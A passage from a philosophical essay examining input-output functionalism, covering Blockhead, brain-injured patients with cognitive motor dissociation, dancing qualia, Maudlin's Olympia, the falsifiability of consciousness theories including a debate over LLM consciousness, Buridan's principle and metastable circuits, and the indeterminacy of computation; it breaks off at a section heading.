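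This reply answers the complaint about writing things in advance. But the demon leaves your brain's regions and neurons arranged as before, whereas only one sheet of the workbook is open at any moment and the others do nothing. Someone who thinks beliefs require a certain internal organisation could therefore agree that you would survive the demon and still deny that Blockhead believes anything.

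Another objection is that Blockhead is too inefficient to count as intelligent. If there were only ten possible patterns of sensory input at each moment, there would be 10<sup>100</sup> possible histories after a hundred moments, and the workbook has to provide for all of them. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid exponential searches of this kind. Pelczar answers that this shows only that Blockhead thinks inefficiently. Warm-blooded animals use more energy than cold-blooded ones to regulate their temperature, but they still regulate it. He gives a similar answer to Jens Kipper, who ties intelligence to data compression. Pelczar thinks the only advantage of compression is that it saves resources.

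He is probably right that a mind could be wasteful, but compression also requires a system to use the same internal resources in many situations. Whatever allows you to recognise a tiger at dusk presumably also helps you recognise one at noon and understand a story about one. In the workbook, the rows for these occasions may have nothing in common except their effects. If having the concept of a tiger means having something that is used on all these occasions, Blockhead lacks the concept, even with unlimited energy.

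### Patients who cannot respond

An input-output functionalist also has to say which outputs count. Clinical evidence suggests that overt behaviour alone is not enough. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), Bodien and colleagues reported a study of brain-injured patients at six centres, 241 of whom had shown no visible response to spoken commands. The researchers asked patients to do tasks such as imagining playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, and recorded their brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging, electroencephalography or both. In 60 of the 241, brain activity changed in line with the instructions. Neurologists call this condition cognitive motor dissociation.

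The true proportion may be higher, because the tests often miss people who can follow commands. Of 112 other patients who did respond visibly at the bedside, only 43 showed the corresponding brain activity.

The 60 patients did not differ from the other 181 in their observable responses to commands. A criterion based on bodily behaviour would put a patient who can keep a task in mind for minutes in the same class as one who cannot understand the instruction. Extending the criterion to dispositions to behave doesn't help, because a patient whose injury prevents all voluntary movement doesn't have those dispositions either.

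The study doesn't count against functionalism about states inside the brain. The researchers recognised these patients by what their brain states did. Hearing a command produced brain activity that differed according to what the command meant. Functionalists define mental states by causes and relations of this kind. A patient could respond to a command without any experience, but the usual reasons for attributing consciousness to someone who squeezes a hand on request apply here too.

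Pelczar rejects overt behaviour for similar reasons and considers other input-output properties. David Armstrong took a mental state to be a state apt to bring about certain behaviour, which allows a paralysed person to have beliefs. But a brain is also apt to bring about behaviour that doesn't match the person's mental state. Suppose Joe is sane, and surgeons rewire the connections between his brain and body so that he behaves as if he were insane. His brain hasn't changed, so it always had the power to produce insane behaviour, but he was never insane.

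David Lewis avoided this result by asking what a brain state normally does in its owner's population. In most people, Joe's brain state leads to sane behaviour. But then your beliefs depend partly on other people. Pelczar imagines a person who forms by chance from a swarm of atoms, with a brain exactly like yours and a paralysed body. This person is the only member of their population, so no brain state normally produces behaviour in that population, and on Lewis's account they have no beliefs.

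Pelczar's own theory, perimetric functionalism, relies only on the brain's edges. The input elements of a human brain are its sensory neurons and the output elements are its motor neurons. (He uses these terms for neurons within the brain.) Its perimetric properties consist of the states of these elements at various times, together with the dispositions of the output elements to respond to the input elements. He expresses such a disposition as a conditional probability:

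Pr(the output elements are in state S<sub>o</sub> a moment from now | the brain survives and the input elements are now in state S<sub>i</sub>) = *x*,

where *x* is suitably high. According to perimetric functionalism, believing that voles are mammals is having a brain with certain properties of this kind. The brain could have them even if nothing else existed. So Joe's beliefs survive his operation, and a paralysed person whose brain is like yours has your beliefs. The words "suitably high" leave a threshold open, but a stricter version of the theory could use the exact probabilities.

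This works well when an injury cuts the connection between the brain's motor neurons and the muscles. But suppose the injury is deeper in the brain. A patient understands the command and imagines playing tennis, but nothing the patient hears or thinks can affect the motor neurons any more. On Pelczar's theory, the patient's beliefs consist in dispositions of the output elements. Those elements have now lost these dispositions, so the theory seems to imply that the patient no longer has the beliefs. Pelczar could move the output surface further in, but besides causing other problems, this would make the theory depend on some of the internal wiring it was supposed to ignore.

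### Dancing qualia

Pelczar holds that experience depends on input-output properties by natural law, though he doesn't identify the two. In a world with our laws, then, two brains with the same input-output properties always have the same experiences. To support this, he adapts an argument from David Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind* (1996).

Blocky's brain is exactly like yours, except that a workbook replaces his visual cortex. The workbook exchanges the same signals with the rest of his brain as your visual cortex exchanges with the rest of yours. Suppose that Blocky nevertheless has no visual experience, or sees green where you see red. A switch now allows us to swap his workbook with your visual cortex. Each time we flip it, Blocky's visual experience should appear or disappear, or its colours should change. Chalmers called such changing experiences dancing qualia. Pelczar thinks that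 they are impossible, for the following reasons:

1. Flipping the switch doesn't change the perimetric properties of Blocky's brain, so it doesn't change his beliefs.
2. So if his experience changed, he would go on believing that it had stayed the same.
3. But a sane and sober person can't fail to notice a sudden, dramatic change in their own experience.
4. So Blocky's experience doesn't change when we flip the switch.
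5. With your visual cortex in place, his brain is physically the same as yours was, so his experience is the same as yours was. Therefore it was also the same when he had the workbook.

Pelczar then extends the conclusion to the other senses and to every pair of brains with the same perimetric properties. On this view, a complete Blockhead would have the experiences of an ordinary person.

He expects critics to attack steps 1 and 3, but both are fairly plausible as long as the argument is about Blocky. The rest of Blocky's brain receives the same signals before and after each flip. If beliefs about experience depend on those other regions, even a mainstream functionalist should agree that those beliefs don't change. A critic could reply that we normally notice changes in our experience because the experience affects those regions, whereas the workbook has been sending them signals that may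 not come from any experience. But then Blocky would be wrong about something that is normally obvious, and he would have no way to find out.

The extension to a complete Blockhead is much weaker. Blocky's workbook matches a visual cortex at the borders of that cortex, while Blockhead's matches a brain only at the sensory and motor neurons. Getting from Blocky to Blockhead would mean replacing larger and larger parts of the brain until none of the natural brain between those neurons was left. At that point, flipping the switch replaces everything that could have noticed a change. We can still say that the beliefs stay the same only if we have already accepted that beliefs are perimetric properties. But if the belief "my experience is steady" is just a pattern in what the motor neurons would do, step 3 is no longer plausible, since a device could keep this pattern steady whether or not there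 was any experience.

One of Pelczar's replies to another objection makes this problem worse. Suppose part of your brain is in one state when you believe something and in another when you believe the opposite. Surgeons change its state, but they also rewire its connections so that the change doesn't affect the rest of your brain. On the perimetric theory, your belief hasn't changed. If it seemed to you through introspection that it had, he suggests, that might be because introspection works by checking this convenient internal part, much as a dashboard gauge relies on a thermometer that can come loose from the engine. This is a reasonable defense of the theory of belief, but it means that what people notice about themselves can depend on internal wiring, and step 3 relies on what people notice.

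Chalmers's version avoids the difficulty because each replacement is a silicon circuit that copies the internal causal structure of the part it replaces. However much of the brain we replace, something with the same structure is still there to register a change. Pelczar's version may show that a component's outputs to its neighbours matter more than what happens inside it, which would support applying the output criterion to components. But a brain made of a thousand small workbooks, connected as the original regions were, would still be very different from a single large workbook.

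### Olympia

Blockhead has a person's dispositions without a brain's activity. In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), Tim Maudlin described a machine called Olympia whose activity stays the same while its dispositions change.

Suppose that running a certain program on a certain input produces an experience. The run is deterministic, so we can work out every step in advance. Maudlin imagines a machine called Olympia, in which an arm moves along a row of water troughs, filling or emptying each one. He arranges the troughs so that this movement reproduces the steps of that one run. Olympia would go through the same motions whatever the input was, so it isn't running the program, which would require responding differently to different inputs. If the experience requires running the program, Olympia presumably doesn't have it.

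Maudlin then adds idle copies of an ordinary machine that does run the program. If the input differs from the expected one, a trigger starts the appropriate copy, which completes the computation correctly. Olympia would now produce the right outputs for every input, and so is running the program and should have the experience. But when the input is as expected, no trigger goes off and the copies do nothing. If someone jams the triggers, Olympia stops running the program, although nothing that happens during the run changes.

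Maudlin finds it incredible that jamming a trigger that was never going to go off could end an experience. He assumes that two systems with the same physical activity over some period have the same experiences during that period. This assumption conflicts with any theory that makes consciousness depend on running a program.

If functional states are supposed to be mental states, Blockhead and Olympia each raise a problem for the output criterion. Blockhead would do everything a person would do but seems to have no mind, so two systems with the same possible outputs can apparently differ mentally. Jamming Olympia's triggers changes what it would do but doesn't seem to change its experience, so a difference in possible outputs doesn't seem to guarantee a different mental state.

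This makes it hard to answer both cases at once. Requiring the right internal organisation as well as the right outputs is the natural response to Blockhead, but it doesn't help with Olympia, because internal organisation also includes what the components would do if other components behaved differently. The natural response to Olympia is to count only what a system actually does, but that would make the bucket of water a parity machine, because it happened to produce "Odd" and "Even" at the right moments.

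A functionalist can reject Maudlin's assumption. If one bridge could bear a lorry and another could not, they still differ physically when both are empty all day. The idle copies likewise make a real difference to what kind of machine Olympia is. But an experience, unlike the strength of a bridge, seems to be something that happens. Pelczar could allow Olympia's experience to survive when someone jams the triggers, because under his natural law brains with the same perimetric properties must have the same experience, but brains with different ones need not have different experiences. He could not say this of her beliefs, if she has any, because he identifies beliefs with perimetric properties.

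### Could an experiment settle it?

Evidence would be better than intuitions about spreadsheets and troughs, but Kleiner and Hoel (2020) argue in *Falsification and consciousness* that the usual kind of experiment can't provide it.

In their framework, an experiment on a physical system produces a dataset *o*. One part, *o*<sub>r</sub>, consists of reports or other behaviour, from which the experimenter infers an experience, inf(*o*). Another part, *o*<sub>i</sub>, describes the system's internal workings, from which a theory of consciousness predicts a set of possible experiences, pred(*o*). The theory fails the test if inf(*o*) is not in pred(*o*), as when a person reports seeing a dog but the theory implies that they are seeing a cat.

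A substitution, as Kleiner and Hoel use the term, replaces the system with another that gives the same reports but whose internal workings differ so much that the theory's two sets of predicted experiences have no member in common. The experimenter infers the same experience in both cases, because the reports are the same. That experience can belong to at most one of the sets, so at least one of the predictions disagrees with the inference. If reports and internal data can vary independently, and the theory doesn't predict the same thing for every system, there is a substitution for every possible report. In that case, either the theory is already false or every inference from reports is wrong.

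Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's causal structure, is the standard example of a theory on which two systems can have the same outputs but different mental states. It holds that a network with feedback loops can be conscious, while a network in which signals travel only forwards cannot. Yet for any network with feedback, there is a purely forward one that gives the same outputs, or outputs as close to them as we like. Mainstream functionalism also allows two systems to differ in experience without differing in their reports. An extreme case is replacing a person with Blockhead, an imagined machine that gives the same replies by looking them up in a table.

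A theory can avoid the substitution problem by making its predictions depend entirely on reports, so that *o*<sub>i</sub> = *f*(*o*<sub>r</sub>) for some function *f*. Then neither a substitution nor anything else can separate the predictions from the inferences. Kleiner and Hoel prove that such a theory is either already false or impossible to falsify with any conceivable data. They include behaviourism and theories based only on inputs and outputs among these theories.

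The output criterion therefore seems to survive substitutions only because no report could count against it. That doesn't make it false, and if the criterion is a definition of mental states, we shouldn't expect an experiment to refute it. But Pelczar claims that a law of nature connects outputs with experience, and we normally expect evidence for such a law. Comparing what people and Blockheads say about their experiences can't provide that evidence, since they say the same things, so he has to rely on the dancing qualia argument.

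Kleiner and Hoel contrast consciousness with temperature. A physicist can measure the motion of a gas's particles with one instrument and its temperature directly with another. In consciousness research, under the usual assumptions, the system's physical state determines both the internal data and the reports, and nothing measures the experience directly. They see two possible solutions. Experience might affect physical events in ways that physics alone would not predict, or someone might find a theory whose predictions depend only partly on reports, though they knew of no such theory.

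Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replies that many substitutions don't change a functionalist's predictions. Two networks may give the same outputs but have different numbers of internal units. Their internal data differ, but a functionalist who cares only about abstract states can assign corresponding patterns in both to the same state, and so predict the same experience. In one of Ganesh's examples, two circuits for a tollbooth both count to eight, one with feedback and one without. The pattern 100 in one circuit plays the same role as 111 in the other.

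This is a good defence of a theory that refers only to abstract states, but it assumes that systems with the same outputs always have the same abstract states. The box with the disconnected switch shows that they might not, because it has two states where a simpler box with the same outputs has one. Merging equivalent states removes the difference, but the predictions then depend only on what the system would output, which brings back the problem of testing them.

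Olympia poses a further problem for the output criterion. During the expected run, she gives the same outputs whether or not her triggers are jammed, but the criterion puts her in different states. If only the reports she actually gives count, and each state goes with a different experience, then jamming the triggers is itself a substitution. Testing her with a different input would show whether the triggers work, but not whether she had the experience during the expected run.

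Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, applies the substitution argument to AI. A language model whose internal settings stay fixed after training has almost the same input-output behaviour as some very wide network with a single hidden layer, and this network behaves the same as some lookup table. A theory that counts the language model as conscious but not the table relies on an internal difference that the outputs don't reflect, so the table falsifies it. A theory that counts both as conscious can't be tested. Hoel explicitly assumes that untestable theories are false, and concludes that these models are not conscious.

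The blog post *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails* attacks this assumption by comparing consciousness with computation. There may be no falsifiable theory of which physical systems really compute, but nobody concludes from this that language models don't compute. The objection seems correct, since input-output functionalism could be both true and untestable. Another post, *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, points out that the table for even a small language model of about 40 gigabytes would need about 10<sup>9641</sup> bytes, so nobody will ever observe its outputs. A commenter who appears to be Hoel replies that a counterexample to a theory doesn't have to be practical to build.

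Hoel thinks the argument may not apply to humans because we learn continually. A static lookup table always gives the same response to the same input, so it can't replace a system whose responses change with experience. But Pelczar's workbook can respond differently to the same input, depending on which sheet is open. If moving to another sheet counts as learning, then a theory that ties consciousness to learning gives us no reason to deny that Blockhead is conscious. If only physical changes like those in a brain count as learning, then Blockhead can give all of a person's reports without learning, which by Hoel's own standard falsifies the theory.

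## Is the output itself always definite?

The output criterion can't be more exact than the outputs it relies on. Physical devices output voltages, movements or particles, which usually vary continuously. Porter uses an imaginary computer to argue that such outputs have borderline cases too.

### A computer made of orbiting masses

The computer exists in a universe of indivisible particles that obey Newton's laws, with something like gravity as the main force. Each bit of its memory is a massive body with one standard orbit around it. The bit is 1 if a medium-sized mass occupies the orbit and 0 if the orbit is empty. The computer changes a bit by putting a mass into the orbit or knocking one out of it.

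To read a bit, the computer sends in a very light probe. If there is a mass in the orbit, the probe swings around it, turns through 180 degrees and returns, which is read as "1". If the orbit is empty, the probe sails straight through and doesn't return, which is read as "0".

But distances and angles in this universe vary continuously, and some arrangements of the masses would turn the probe through 90 degrees, which presumably doesn't count as a return. A turn of 179.999999 degrees presumably does, since a computer that can tolerate any disturbance at all should tolerate an error of a millionth of a degree. The output changes between 1 and 0 somewhere between these two angles, but we can't determine where from the turn itself.

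The natural response is to look at what the probe does next, because a return matters only through its effect on another part of the computer. If the receiving system catches every probe that turns more than 172 degrees and no others, then 172 degrees is the boundary, and there is a good reason for it.

Porter anticipates this response and points out that the receiving system also consists of masses at continuously varying distances. Some arrangements would catch probes from a wide range of angles, and others only from a narrow range. Catching a probe also moves some of the masses to new positions, and they could move only part of the way. For example, a probe that arrives at 172 degrees might drag a mass halfway to its new orbit. To find out whether that counts as a 1, we would have to look at the next system, which has edge cases of its own.

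Porter concludes that any exact angle would be an arbitrary line with no functional consequence. The regress alone doesn't show this, because each stage could narrow the range of angles that produce an ambiguous response. Suppose that range is one degree at the first receiver, and each later stage cuts it to a hundredth of its previous size. After five more stages, it is a ten-billionth of a degree. If it ever shrank to nothing, there would be an exact angle at which the computer's later behaviour changed. So we need to know whether a physical process can shrink the range to nothing.

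### Buridan's principle

Lamport (2012), in *Buridan's Principle*, argues that if a physical device has to produce one of several distinct results from a continuously varying input, then for any deadline, some inputs will leave it without a result when the deadline arrives. The name comes from the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan and a donkey that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

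Put one bale at position 0 and the other at position 1, and let the donkey start at *x*. Let A<sub>t</sub>(*x*) be its position after *t* seconds, and assume that once it reaches a bale it stays there. The proof has five steps:

1. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A<sub>t</sub>(0) = 0 and A<sub>t</sub>(1) = 1.
2. The donkey is a physical mechanism, so its position at time *t* depends continuously on where it started. A small enough change in *x* makes only a small change in A<sub>t</sub>(*x*).
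3. A continuous function that takes the values 0 and 1 also takes every value in between. So from some starting position the donkey is exactly halfway between the bales at time *t*.
4. By continuity again, starting positions close enough to that one also leave the donkey somewhere between the bales. So there is a whole range of such positions.
5. This holds for every *t*, including a *t* long enough for the donkey to starve.

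The proof makes no assumptions about how the donkey chooses. The blog post *Events of low probability* points out that if the donkey strongly prefers the bale on its right, the balance point moves left of centre, to where the preference exactly offsets the attraction of the nearer bale. The same reasoning applies to Porter's computer if *x* is the probe's angle and A<sub>t</sub>(*x*) is the position of the mass it is supposed to move.

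Lamport and Palais (2017) prove a more general version in *On the Glitch Phenomenon*. One of their examples is an arbiter, a circuit that determines which of two signals came first. It receives one pulse on each of two wires, and should send out a positive pulse if the first wire's pulse arrives first and a negative pulse otherwise. Suppose we gradually slide one input pulse past the other. If the circuit is continuous, its output must change gradually from a positive pulse to a negative one, but the circuit must not produce a pulse of intermediate size. This is possible only if the positive pulse comes later and later until it never comes, and the negative pulse then appears in the distant future and comes earlier and earlier. So for any deadline, some inputs produce no pulse before it, and at least one input never produces a pulse.

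The conclusion depends on continuity, which *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* derives for deterministic devices whose parts behave in the same way at all times and satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how quickly nearby states can move apart. FitzHugh (1955) noted in *Mathematical Models of Threshold Phenomena in the Nerve Membrane* that equations that violate this condition can avoid the conclusion. For example, suppose an object moves away from a balance point at a speed, in metres per second, equal to the cube root of its distance from that point in metres. Two objects that start barely to either side of the point will each be about 2.8 metres from it after three seconds, still on opposite sides, however close together they started.

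FitzHugh also observed that scientists usually describe processes involving many molecules with smooth functions, which do not behave like this. Lamport thinks physicists generally require continuity of any meaningful theory, but he acknowledges that no experiment could establish continuity, because every measurement has finite precision. An arbiter that has gone a week without producing a result might still always produce one within a year. Experiments can show, however, that a decision sometimes takes far longer than usual. A suitable test circuit can make an arbiter that normally takes a microsecond hang for milliseconds.

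### Default rules, noise and quantum mechanics

People who hear of the principle usually propose a way around it, most often a default rule such as telling the donkey to go right whenever it can't decide. Lamport replies that the donkey must then decide whether it can decide, and from some starting positions it won't have settled that question by the deadline either.

If a defender of the output criterion counted "undecided" as a third output alongside 0 and 1, the criterion would need an exact boundary between 0 and "undecided" and another between "undecided" and 1. Engineers face the same difficulty when they try to detect undecided signals. *Metastability-Containing Circuits* (2016) cites a proof by Marino that no digital circuit can reliably avoid, resolve or detect such signals.

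An undecided output can also have conflicting effects. In Lamport's example, 0 volts represents a 0 and 5 volts represents a 1, but an undecided circuit puts 2.5 volts on a wire. Some circuits connected to the wire may treat this as a 0 and others as a 1. *Quantum-mechanical motion and the stillness of experimental records* describes the same problem in a one-bit memory, where two readings of one undecided record can disagree.

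Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, describes an interplanetary spacecraft whose power supply began to smoke after the craft had passed a year of tests. Two parallel circuits had received the same badly timed signal. One settled on 1 and the other on 0, and the contradiction switched on too many units at once.

Such conflicts are a serious problem for the output criterion. If every recipient treated 2.5 volts as a 0, we could classify the sender's state as 0 by its effects. But when one recipient treats the voltage as a 0 and another treats it as a 1, the effects support both classifications. A functionalist could say that the sender is in state 0 relative to one recipient and state 1 relative to the other, but then the sender has no single state. The voltage may still be exactly 2.5, but classifying states by exact voltage would give up the division into 0 and 1.

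Noise, another commonly suggested solution, doesn't rule out a delay. Nobody can balance a ball on a knife edge, because tiny vibrations will make it fall. Lamport agrees that random vibrations make it impossible to starve the donkey on purpose, but it can still starve by accident. If someone drops the ball at a random position, vibrations are as likely to keep it from falling as to make it fall. Lamport and Palais treat noise as one more unpredictable input. Noise makes it harder to know which inputs will cause a delay, but some still will.

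Quantum mechanics is more promising, because some measurements can have only discrete results. The spin of an electron, measured along a given direction, is always up or down. Lamport imagines an arbiter that uses this fact. One magnet sets the electron's spin according to the signal, an accelerator pushes the electron forwards, and a second magnet deflects it into an upper or a lower detector. Even if the signal is halfway between its two values, the electron apparently has to hit one detector or the other in a fixed time.

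Lamport's answer relies on the uncertainty principle. To get a result by a deadline, we have to start the electron within a limited region of space. This gives its momentum an unlimited spread, so there is some chance that it moves too fast for the second magnet to deflect it properly and passes between the detectors. Lamport reports that a later, more careful analysis of this apparatus supported his conclusion, but he admits he has no general argument covering every quantum device, so his principle is less secure in quantum physics than in classical physics.

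Even a successful quantum arbiter would be of limited use to the output criterion. It would give a definite result for a halfway signal, but the same microstate could randomly produce a 0 or a 1, so the output would not tell us which state the device had been in.

### How long a circuit can stay undecided

Even a simple memory circuit can have an output that is neither high nor low. A latch stores one bit in a loop of two inverters, components that turn a high voltage into a low one and a low voltage into a high one. The loop has two stable states, in which one inverter's output is high and the other's is low. It also has a balance point, where both outputs are between high and low. Ginosar compares the circuit at this point to a ball at the top of a hump between two hollows.

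Let *v* be the initial difference between the two voltages. Near the balance point the inverters amplify this difference, so it grows at a rate proportional to its size. After time *t* it is

*v* × exp(*t*/T),

where T is the circuit's time constant, which depends on its components. Suppose we count the latch as decided once the difference reaches some limit L in either direction. This takes a time of T × ln(L/|*v*|). The table gives some examples for a limit of 0.1 volts and a time constant of 10 picoseconds, which Ginosar considers typical of a fast modern chip. A picosecond is a trillionth of a second.

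| Initial offset *v* | Time until decided, in multiples of T | Time until decided, in picoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millivolt | 4.6 | 46 |
| 1 microvolt | 11.5 | 115 |
| 10 picovolts | 23.0 | 230 |
| exactly 0 | never | never |

If the initial offsets are spread evenly between −L and L, the latches still undecided at time *t* are those that started with |*v*| below L × exp(−*t*/T). They make up a fraction exp(−*t*/T) of the total. This fraction is about 0.000045, or one in 22,000, at *t* = 10T. At *t* = 40T, which is less than half a nanosecond on the fast chip, it is about 4 in 10<sup>18</sup>.

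Engineers can make the probability that a latch has not settled as small as they like by waiting a little longer, but they can't make it zero. The output criterion is supposed to classify every physically possible state, yet for any given time limit, some of the latch's microstates lead to no definite output.

The edges of this gap are also arbitrary. We chose 0.1 volts as the limit, but 0.2 volts would have been just as reasonable. The higher limit doubles the range of initial offsets that leave the latch undecided at a given deadline. So a latch that counts as decided under the 0.1-volt limit may count as undecided under the 0.2-volt limit, though it behaves the same way.

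The gap matters more in slower systems. If some process in the brain had a time constant of 10 milliseconds, a tenth of a second would be only ten time constants. Lamport mentions two psychological models of how long people take to choose between two alternatives. Both predict that the time rises to infinity as the alternatives approach perfect balance. In notes on the history of *Buridan's Principle*, he recalls a psychology paper whose theoretical formula had this property and fitted the data perfectly, but its author drew a curve with a finite maximum through the data and never mentioned the infinity.

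### The eventual output

Without a deadline, the output criterion does much better. Any positive offset, however small, eventually takes the latch to 1, and any negative offset eventually takes it to 0. Only an offset of exactly zero leaves it undecided forever. So each offset belongs to one of three classes, with no borderline cases.

The boundary at zero is not arbitrary either, because a line at one microvolt would group some latches that end at 1 with latches that end at 0. It also no longer matters whether we set the limit at 0.1 or 0.2 volts, because a latch that reaches 0.1 volts will also reach 0.2. The boundary is still thin when a latch is described in full, with many variables. FitzHugh describes it, for systems of this kind, as a surface with one dimension fewer than the space of possible states, called the *separatrix*. A state picked at random from a smooth spread of states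 has zero probability of landing exactly on this surface.

This is consistent with Buridan's principle. Lamport and Palais explain that the final state can jump as the initial state varies, even though the state at any given time depends continuously on the initial state. As the deadline moves later, the undecided range shrinks towards a single point but always has some width. In notes on *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, Lamport recalls that people used to be very hard to convince of the principle because they thought continuity didn't apply to a circuit with only discrete stable states. They were right that the final states are discrete, but overlooked how long the circuit might take to reach one.

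So Porter is wrong if he means that physics based on continuous quantities never provides an exact and well-founded boundary between computational states. An isolated, deterministic latch provides one. His orbiting masses don't, because without friction they never settle into one of two stable conditions, and the probe can fly off at any angle. Real circuits can settle because they lose energy as heat.

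### A noisy brain at a particular moment

This result is much harder to apply to a brain. A brain isolated from its surroundings has no blood supply, so its output will eventually be the same whatever its owner was experiencing. Even with an artificial blood supply, the brain's parts may not settle as a latch does.

A neuron's output may not be definite, although people often describe the nerve impulse as all-or-none. Neurons return to their resting state after both full and failed impulses. FitzHugh studied Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the squid giant axon, an unusually thick nerve fibre, and found that after a brief stimulus the model's only equilibrium is the resting state. Full and failed impulses in the model therefore differ only in what happens before it returns to rest, and this varies continuously with the stimulus.

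The response changes extremely steeply with the stimulus. FitzHugh calculated the effects of two stimuli that initially shifted the membrane's voltage by 6.373043 and 6.372943 millivolts. The first produced an impulse and the second did not, and 7.9 milliseconds later the two voltages were 98 millivolts apart. All the intermediate responses therefore come from stimuli within a range of a ten-thousandth of a millivolt. FitzHugh estimated that random electrical noise in the membrane is nearly twice as large as this range, so an experimenter would hardly ever see those responses. He considered the threshold sharp enough for a model of a nerve, but it is not an exact boundary. Cole, Guttman and Bezanilla later presented evidence, in *Nerve Membrane Excitation without Threshold* (1970), that the response of a real squid axon varies smoothly and continuously with the stimulating current.

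Some larger circuit in the brain might still behave like a latch, for example by storing whether an impulse occurred, but noise would then be a problem. Ginosar puts thermal noise in a latch at between a microvolt and a millivolt. Suppose the random disturbances during a decision have the same effect as shifting the initial offset by a random amount, with a standard deviation of one microvolt. A latch will then end at 1 about 99.9% of the time if its initial offset is +3 microvolts, 84% if it is +1 microvolt, 54% if it is +0.1 microvolts, and 50.0004% if it is +10 picovolts. The boundary at zero, which determined the output of the isolated latch, now separates nearby states that would behave almost identically.

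In *Tails of exit times from unstable equilibria on the line*, Bakhtin and Pajor-Gyulai (2018) study noisy systems that stay near an unstable balance point for an unusually long time. If the noise has size ε, the typical time to leave is roughly proportional to ln(1/ε). Staying more than twice that long is rare, with a probability roughly proportional to ε. In the limit of small noise, the system's chance of leaving on either side after such a long stay does not depend on where near the balance point it started, so the output in these cases carries no information about the initial state.

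A functionalist could draw the boundary where both outcomes are equally likely. Scientists who study noisy systems use such boundaries, as *Geometric early warning indicator from stochastic separatrix structure* (2026) does for an ecosystem that can switch between a normal state and a bloom. But this boundary depends on the amount of noise, and it need not pass through the balance point. *Pathways to self-organization* (2016) likewise explains that the surface of equal odds generally differs from the top of the barrier between two stable states. If conscious states had such boundaries, slightly warming a brain could change the noise and therefore which experience a given microstate produced. It is also unclear why the boundary should be at 50%, since a system with a 49.9% chance of ending at 1 behaves almost exactly like one with a 50.1% chance.

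Using exact probabilities, as in Putnam's probabilistic automata, would avoid this choice. But two brains would almost never have exactly the same probabilities, just as they would almost never have exactly the same voltages.

We could also treat noise as a reflection of our ignorance. In classical physics, as Lamport points out, anyone who knew the position and velocity of every atom in the universe could predict every vibration. We could then restore the exact boundary by including the surroundings in the microstate, but the boundary would now divide states of the brain and its surroundings together. Two people with identical brains might be in different mental states because a lorry is about to drive past one of them. The longer we wait for the output, the more of the surroundings we have to include, and with unlimited time there may be no limit to how much of the universe matters. This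 is a strange result for anyone who thinks that an experience depends on what is happening in the brain.

Timing would be a problem even without noise. Suppose whether someone sees a flash of red depends on a latch in their brain, and the experience lasts 10T. Ann's latch starts at +10 picovolts and Ben's at −10 picovolts, and their brains are otherwise the same. When the experience ends, their latches still differ by less than half a microvolt. If the eventual output settles which state each of them is in, Ann sees the flash and Ben doesn't, even though the difference between them had almost no effect during the experience.

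A functionalist can consistently say that the difference was there from the start, because the two latches were already disposed to end up in different states. But Ann might have finished seeing the flash before her brain did anything noticeably different from Ben's. A loud noise in the next moment could then push both latches to 0, and the difference would never have had any effect.

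## What decides which physical events count as which output?

Even if we solved these problems of timing and noise, we would still need to know which voltages count as the same output, because the output criterion puts two microstates in the same functional state only if their outputs match. We could measure 3 volts clearly and still not know whether it counts as the same output as 1 volt, 8 volts or neither.

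### One device, two logic gates

*Computation, Implementation, Cognition* (Shagrir, 2012) describes a device whose classification depends on this choice. It has two input wires and one output wire. It emits 5–10 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, 0–2.5 volts if both are below 2.5 volts, and 2.5–5 volts otherwise. A computer could use it as a logic gate, which takes two binary digits and gives one. An AND gate gives a 1 only if both inputs are 1s, while an OR gate gives a 1 if at least one input is a 1. In the table, "low" means below 2.5 volts, "middle" means 2.5–5 volts and "high" means above 5 volts.

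| One input | Other input | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If middle and high both count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low | middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle | middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle | high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

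The same device, without any alteration, is an AND gate if we set the line between 0 and 1 at 5 volts and an OR gate if we set it at 2.5 volts.

Neither line is arbitrary in Porter's sense, since the device's behaviour changes at both voltages. A line at 3.7 volts might not give a logic gate, because two inputs of 3 volts could produce an output of either 3 or 4. Counting only the middle range as 1 doesn't work either. Two low inputs give a low output, but a low and a high input give a middle one, so two 0s would sometimes produce a 0 and sometimes a 1. The device's behaviour therefore rules out most ways of sorting the voltages, but it leaves two, with no reason to prefer either.

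The problem arises even when the boundaries between outputs are clear. In Shagrir (2022), *The Nature of Physical Computation*, gaps separate the ranges of 0–3, 4–6 and 7–10 volts, yet the same two gates result. The theorem about minimal machines doesn't determine whether 3 volts belongs with 1 volt or with 8, because it takes the list of outputs as given.

Larger machines have the same problem. Shagrir combines the device with a second one. With the line between middle and high, the second device gives a 1 when exactly one input is 1, and the pair adds two binary digits, so that 1 and 1 make 10, the binary numeral for two. With the line between low and middle, both devices are OR gates, and the same pair turns 1 and 1 into 11. Nir Fresco, Jack Copeland and Marty Wolf have studied such cases systematically under the name "the indeterminacy of computation". As Shagrir reports, they proved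 that once a system has five or more gates of this kind, the rival readings are very unlikely to amount to the same logical function. So we can't assume that the ambiguity would disappear in a system as large as a brain.

A simpler ambiguity, over which voltage stands for 1, is less of a problem for the output criterion. Mark Sprevak describes a gate that uses only 0 and 5 volts, and emits 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. It is an AND gate if 5 volts stands for 1, and an OR gate if 0 volts stands for 1. A defender of the output criterion can ignore this ambiguity because swapping the labels leaves the same microstates grouped together, whereas moving the line in Shagrir's device changes the groups.

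### Does content select the computation?

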